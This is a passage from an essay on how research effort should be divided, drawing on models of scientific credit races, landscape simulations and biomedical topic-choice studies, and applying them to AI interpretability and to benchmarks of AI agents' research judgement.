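where *H* is the total ability of everyone in the race. The first term is the value of the prize, *V*, times the scientist's chance of winning it. The second is the credit the scientist gives up elsewhere, at a rate of *x* per unit of ability, while the race lasts. A race lasts *d*/*H* on average, where *d* is the problem's difficulty. *F* is the cost of getting started.

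In one example, Alice, Bob and Carol could each try to decipher symbols in cave art. Their abilities are 10, 5 and 4, the prize is worth 20, the difficulty is 5, starting costs 4 and *x* is 1. If Alice and Bob enter, Alice can expect to gain 6 and Bob 1. Carol would lose 0.84 by joining them, so she stays out. In the model's favoured outcome, the most able scientists work on the popular problem and the rest carry on with their ordinary work.

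Bergstrom and colleagues find that a race for credit can attract more or fewer scientists than is best for society, depending on how far the benefits and burdens for scientists differ from those for society.

Letting teams publish partial results can help or hurt. In another example, two teams can study the collapse of halibut fisheries, looking first for the cause and then for a remedy. If the first team to find the cause publishes it immediately, the weaker team drops out, because starting on the remedy would cost it more than it could expect to gain. If the teams can publish only a complete solution, both work on the whole problem and finish sooner, and the benefit to society rises from 122.94 to 126.98. In an example about an unknown disease, which uses different numbers, the freedom to publish early brings in a second team that would otherwise have stayed out.

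Interpretability researchers publish partial results quickly. This draws people into the first stage of a problem, such as finding a feature, but could leave few of them with a reason to finish a long explanation of how a network works. The model shows this is possible, but nobody seems to have measured whether it happens in interpretability.

### When everyone should work on the same thing

The ten-team example favours a split because of its assumptions. Changing them one at a time shows which ones matter most.

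| Changed assumption | Best split | Chance of success at that split | Chance with all ten on practical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 / 4 | 0.706 | 0.599 |
| Ambitious results have a 50% chance of arriving in time | 7 / 3 | 0.648 | 0.599 |
| Ambitious results have a 10% chance of arriving in time | 8 / 2 | 0.607 | 0.599 |
| Both kinds of work need an assumption that is 80% likely to be true | 6 / 4 | 0.664 | 0.599 |
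| Both kinds of work need an assumption that is 60% likely to be true | 10 / 0 | 0.599 | 0.599 |
| Each team closes a tenth of the gap, not half | 10 / 0 | 0.391 | 0.391 |

The second and third rows add a deadline. Google DeepMind's team thinks AGI could arrive within two to five years, and ambitious results that come after that may be too late. Because the deadline is uncertain, the best split depends on the chance that ambitious work will finish in time. In this example, even a 10% chance justifies two ambitious teams, because the ninth and tenth practical teams add so little. If ambitious work certainly couldn't finish in time, all ten teams should do practical work.

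A field can change its split later, but long-term work is harder to postpone. A practical project that takes six months can wait for next year's models and may even be more useful then. Research that needs eight years usually can't be done by eight teams in one year, which is a reason to keep at least a few people on it even when most of the effort is going into urgent problems. But if there is plenty of time, future researchers will be able to do some of the long-term work, so the people who start now add only what their successors couldn't have done as well or as soon.

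The next two rows drop the assumption of independence. Suppose that neither kind of work can succeed unless some shared assumption is true, for example that a model's important concepts correspond to directions in its activations. If that assumption is true with probability *s*, and each kind of work keeps the same overall odds as before, the chance of at least one success is

*p* + *a* − *pa*/*s*.

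With *s* at 0.8, the best split is still 6/4, but it is less valuable. With *s* at 0.6, practical work with enough teams succeeds almost whenever the assumption is true, so ambitious teams add almost nothing. A funder who backs both a practical and an ambitious SAE project may therefore be less diversified than it thinks. Leo Gao, however, expects deep understanding to matter most when new kinds of AI break the simpler methods. If he is right, ambitious work would tend to succeed where practical work fails, and would be worth more than the original example suggests.

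In the last row, returns diminish more slowly because each team closes only a tenth of the remaining gap. The tenth practical team still adds more than two percentage points, so moving it to ambitious work would lower the field's chance of success. Concentrating researchers on one problem is right when the problem is large enough to keep them all usefully busy and the alternative is much less promising. Many people who joined during the SAE years probably thought SAE research met both conditions, though it was harder to judge whether the problem was really that large.

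The best split depends less on the value of success than one might expect. If an ambitious success is worth three times as much as a practical one, the best split moves to 5/5. At ten times, it moves to 4/6, with the larger share on ambitious work. This assumes that when the field has both kinds of success, it benefits only from the more valuable one. Each team added to ambitious work contributes less than the one before, so even someone who thinks that work is far more important should want several teams elsewhere.

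None of these splits is a target for interpretability, because nobody knows the real success rates and there are more than two options. Barez and colleagues describe six research orientations, including studying how models acquire their abilities during training, having models interpret themselves, and automating interpretability. The example is useful because it leads each researcher and funder to ask how much the next team would add, given the teams already there.

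### Simulated scientists

The scientists in Kitcher's model know their options and the odds, but in a simulation that Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon built in 2009, they have to discover them. Each position on a map represents an approach to a topic, and its height represents the importance of what scientists would learn there. *Modeling and Analysis of Scholar Mobility on Scientific Landscape* (Ying, Venkatramanan and Chiu, 2015) summarises the simulation's three kinds of scientist. "Controls" move uphill and ignore everyone else, "followers" go only to positions that others have visited, and "mavericks" go only to unvisited ones.

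Communities of mavericks did much better than communities of controls, and communities of followers did worse than both. Adding mavericks to a community of followers made the followers more productive. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that a mixture would be best in many fields, since being a maverick can demand more of the individual.

Jason McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson replied in 2015 that some of these conclusions came from errors in Weisberg and Muldoon's model. They argued that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy, and that Weisberg and Muldoon hadn't shown that a division of labour helps. They also found reasons to doubt that copying others is useful on more complicated landscapes. Johanna Thoma objected the same year that the original results seemed to favour a community of only mavericks, which she blamed on implausible assumptions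 about how scientists move. In her own model, a mixture helped as long as scientists could move far enough from their current approach and knew enough about what others were doing.

Ying and colleagues raise a different problem, crowding. In their model, unlike in the original, scientists use up topics as they collect value from them, and drop out if they go too long without collecting enough. They replace the controls with "experts", who always move to the most valuable topic they can see, and add a fourth type that prefers established areas. Communities made up only of experts made the most progress when they were small. Once they had more than about 150 members, the experts crowded onto the same few topics and progress suffered. In mixed communities, experts who could see further did worse, because more of them spotted the same opportunities.

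Mavericks covered the most ground but were the most vulnerable to a harsh job market. Many more dropped out early when past achievements lost value quickly. Interpretability may be harsh in this way, since a result about last year's model can soon look dated, and newcomers often have only a few months to produce something.

The figure of 150 comes from the simulated map, so it can't show whether interpretability is too crowded. The models' results differ mainly because of their assumptions about how far scientists can see and move, and nobody has measured either for interpretability researchers. The models do make it plausible that good judgement doesn't prevent crowding if everyone has the same judgement and information.

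### How far biomedicine falls short

*Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues, 2015) compares the choices biomedical scientists made with others they could have made. It represents knowledge as a network of molecules, much as Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans did in their work on risk, and treats science as a series of experiments that gradually reveal the network's links.

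The science writer Philip Ball explains the method in *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*. The team used biochemistry papers from 1976 to 2010 and described each strategy for choosing experiments by five numbers, including how strongly scientists prefer molecules that already have many links. A strategy was more efficient the fewer experiments it needed to find a given share of the links now known. For example, a strategy that found half of them in 5,000 experiments would be twice as efficient as one that took 10,000.

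According to UChicago Medicine, the team tested thousands of strategies on a supercomputer. The efficient ones involved taking more risks as a field matured and looking for links between more distant molecules. Scientists instead concentrated increasingly on well-known, central molecules. Publishing failures would also have sped up discovery, because other scientists could have avoided repeating them.

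Two other studies give a sense of how large such gaps can be. *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge* examined how biologists mapped the interactions between yeast genes. By 1995, the midpoint for physical interactions between proteins, the map covered 390 genes. That was 40% fewer than the roughly 655 it would have covered if biologists had found the same interactions in random order. For another kind of interaction, the figures were 454 and about 676.

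*The Clinical Trials Puzzle* (2023) found that over 96% of recorded drug trials focused on previously tested targets. The tested drugs covered only 12% of the network of interacting human proteins, and at the current rate it would take 170 years to reach every protein that a drug could target. In the paper's model of this pattern, researchers test about 21 new targets a year, while 175 drugs, or 17% of the total, target a single protein.

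These comparisons somewhat overstate the waste. A drug needs several trials before doctors can use it, so a high share of repeated targets is unavoidable. Random order is also a strange ideal for yeast biology, because scientists have good reasons to learn more about an important gene before moving on to an obscure one. Rzhetsky and colleagues' measure rewards finding links, but explaining how a known drug works can be very useful even if it adds no links.

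It is also unclear why scientists choose as they do. Jon Lorsch, who directed one of the NIH's institutes, said in Nautilus' *Why Is Biomedical Research So Conservative?* that most scientists don't want to be conservative but become so when they fear losing their funding. In Inside Science's *Is Science Getting Less Risky?* (2015), Daniele Fanelli, who studies research practices, called the evidence impressive but said it doesn't show whether policy causes the caution or scientists are choosing rationally for scientific reasons. A third possibility is that ideas travel slowly. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* reports that scientists accumulate discoveries faster when the facts involved started out closer together in the citation network.

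The most useful result for interpretability is that focusing on a small part of the network works well in a new field, where many experiments succeed, but becomes wasteful as the field matures, as Rzhetsky told the university. Interpretability is new, so some concentration is reasonable, but parts of it mature quickly. After less than two years of heavy work on SAEs, some researchers decided that refining them further was bringing little benefit.

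It is easier to recommend that interpretability researchers publish their failures. This would take about as much work as writing a blog post, though they would get little credit for it.

### What AI research agents change

AI agents can now do part of this work. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The models proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments for every participant. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two attempting each problem.

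Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A ratio of 2 means, for example, that the model took 20 hours to reach a result that took the expert 40. The model's runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has improved more steadily, doubling about every 15 months.

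The tasks favoured quick experimentation, and every participant could see a reliable score for each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score and how it was calculated on four problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts it was compared with had still had the scores. Many interpretability questions look more like this harder version. Claude Fable 5.1 also rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was just noise, which is a mistake in any field. The best human experts measured the noise first.

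In a sample of 540 of the models' final submissions, none contained a component new to the research literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so this isn't a clear disadvantage for the models.

*TastyBench*, an earlier proposal for measuring research judgement, distinguishes "strategic taste", which is choosing what problem to work on, from "tactical taste", which is choosing how to work on it. *TasteVal* gives every participant the problem to solve, so Opus 5.5's result is about tactical taste, but dividing a field's people well depends mostly on strategic taste.

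Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, come closer to testing the choice of problem. They asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and counted an answer as right if it matched the judgement of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 was right on 60% of 92 pairs, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so its result is hard to distinguish from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would have agreed with the judgements 77% of the time.

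The researchers in *TASTE* revised their scores after talking to one another, while the models had no chance to do so. A reader pointed this out in the discussion of the paper, and the team confirmed it. Before those conversations, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, so experts evidently find it hard to judge proposals too.

Agreement with experts is also a risky goal for an agent that helps choose problems. If experts tend to prefer the same popular topics, an agent that predicts their preferences perfectly will recommend those topics to everyone. Those topics could become more crowded if the field relied on the agent, even though each recommendation looked sensible. Hao and colleagues found that AI-assisted papers cover a narrower range of topics, which is a reason to watch for this, though they studied other kinds of AI.

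Agents could change the best division of people in the ten-team example. Suppose they let each practical team do the work of two but don't help the ambitious teams, because practical work has clearer scores. The best split then changes from six practical and four ambitious teams to four practical and six ambitious, since fewer people can do nearly all the practical work worth doing. But if teams choose work for the credit, seven stay practical and three ambitious. To move them to the best split, funders or employers would have to make ambitious work more attractive.

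If agents instead double the output of all ten teams, the field's chance of success with a 6/4 split rises only from 0.706 to 0.719, because both kinds of work are already close to their limits. In this example, adding a third, independent kind of work would help more than doubling output, even if that work could never have more than a 20% chance of success. Ten teams split 5/3/2 would have a 0.737 chance without any agents.

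Faster agents could also be a reason to postpone long-term work. If they can soon reverse-engineer networks with a fraction of today's effort, people might do better to spend the next few years on urgent problems. That depends on agents becoming good at work without a clear score, which *TasteVal* mostly doesn't measure. Agents would also need a way to tell whether an explanation of a network is correct, and researchers don't yet have a test strict enough for that. Developing one is long-term work that people would have to do before handing the rest to agents.
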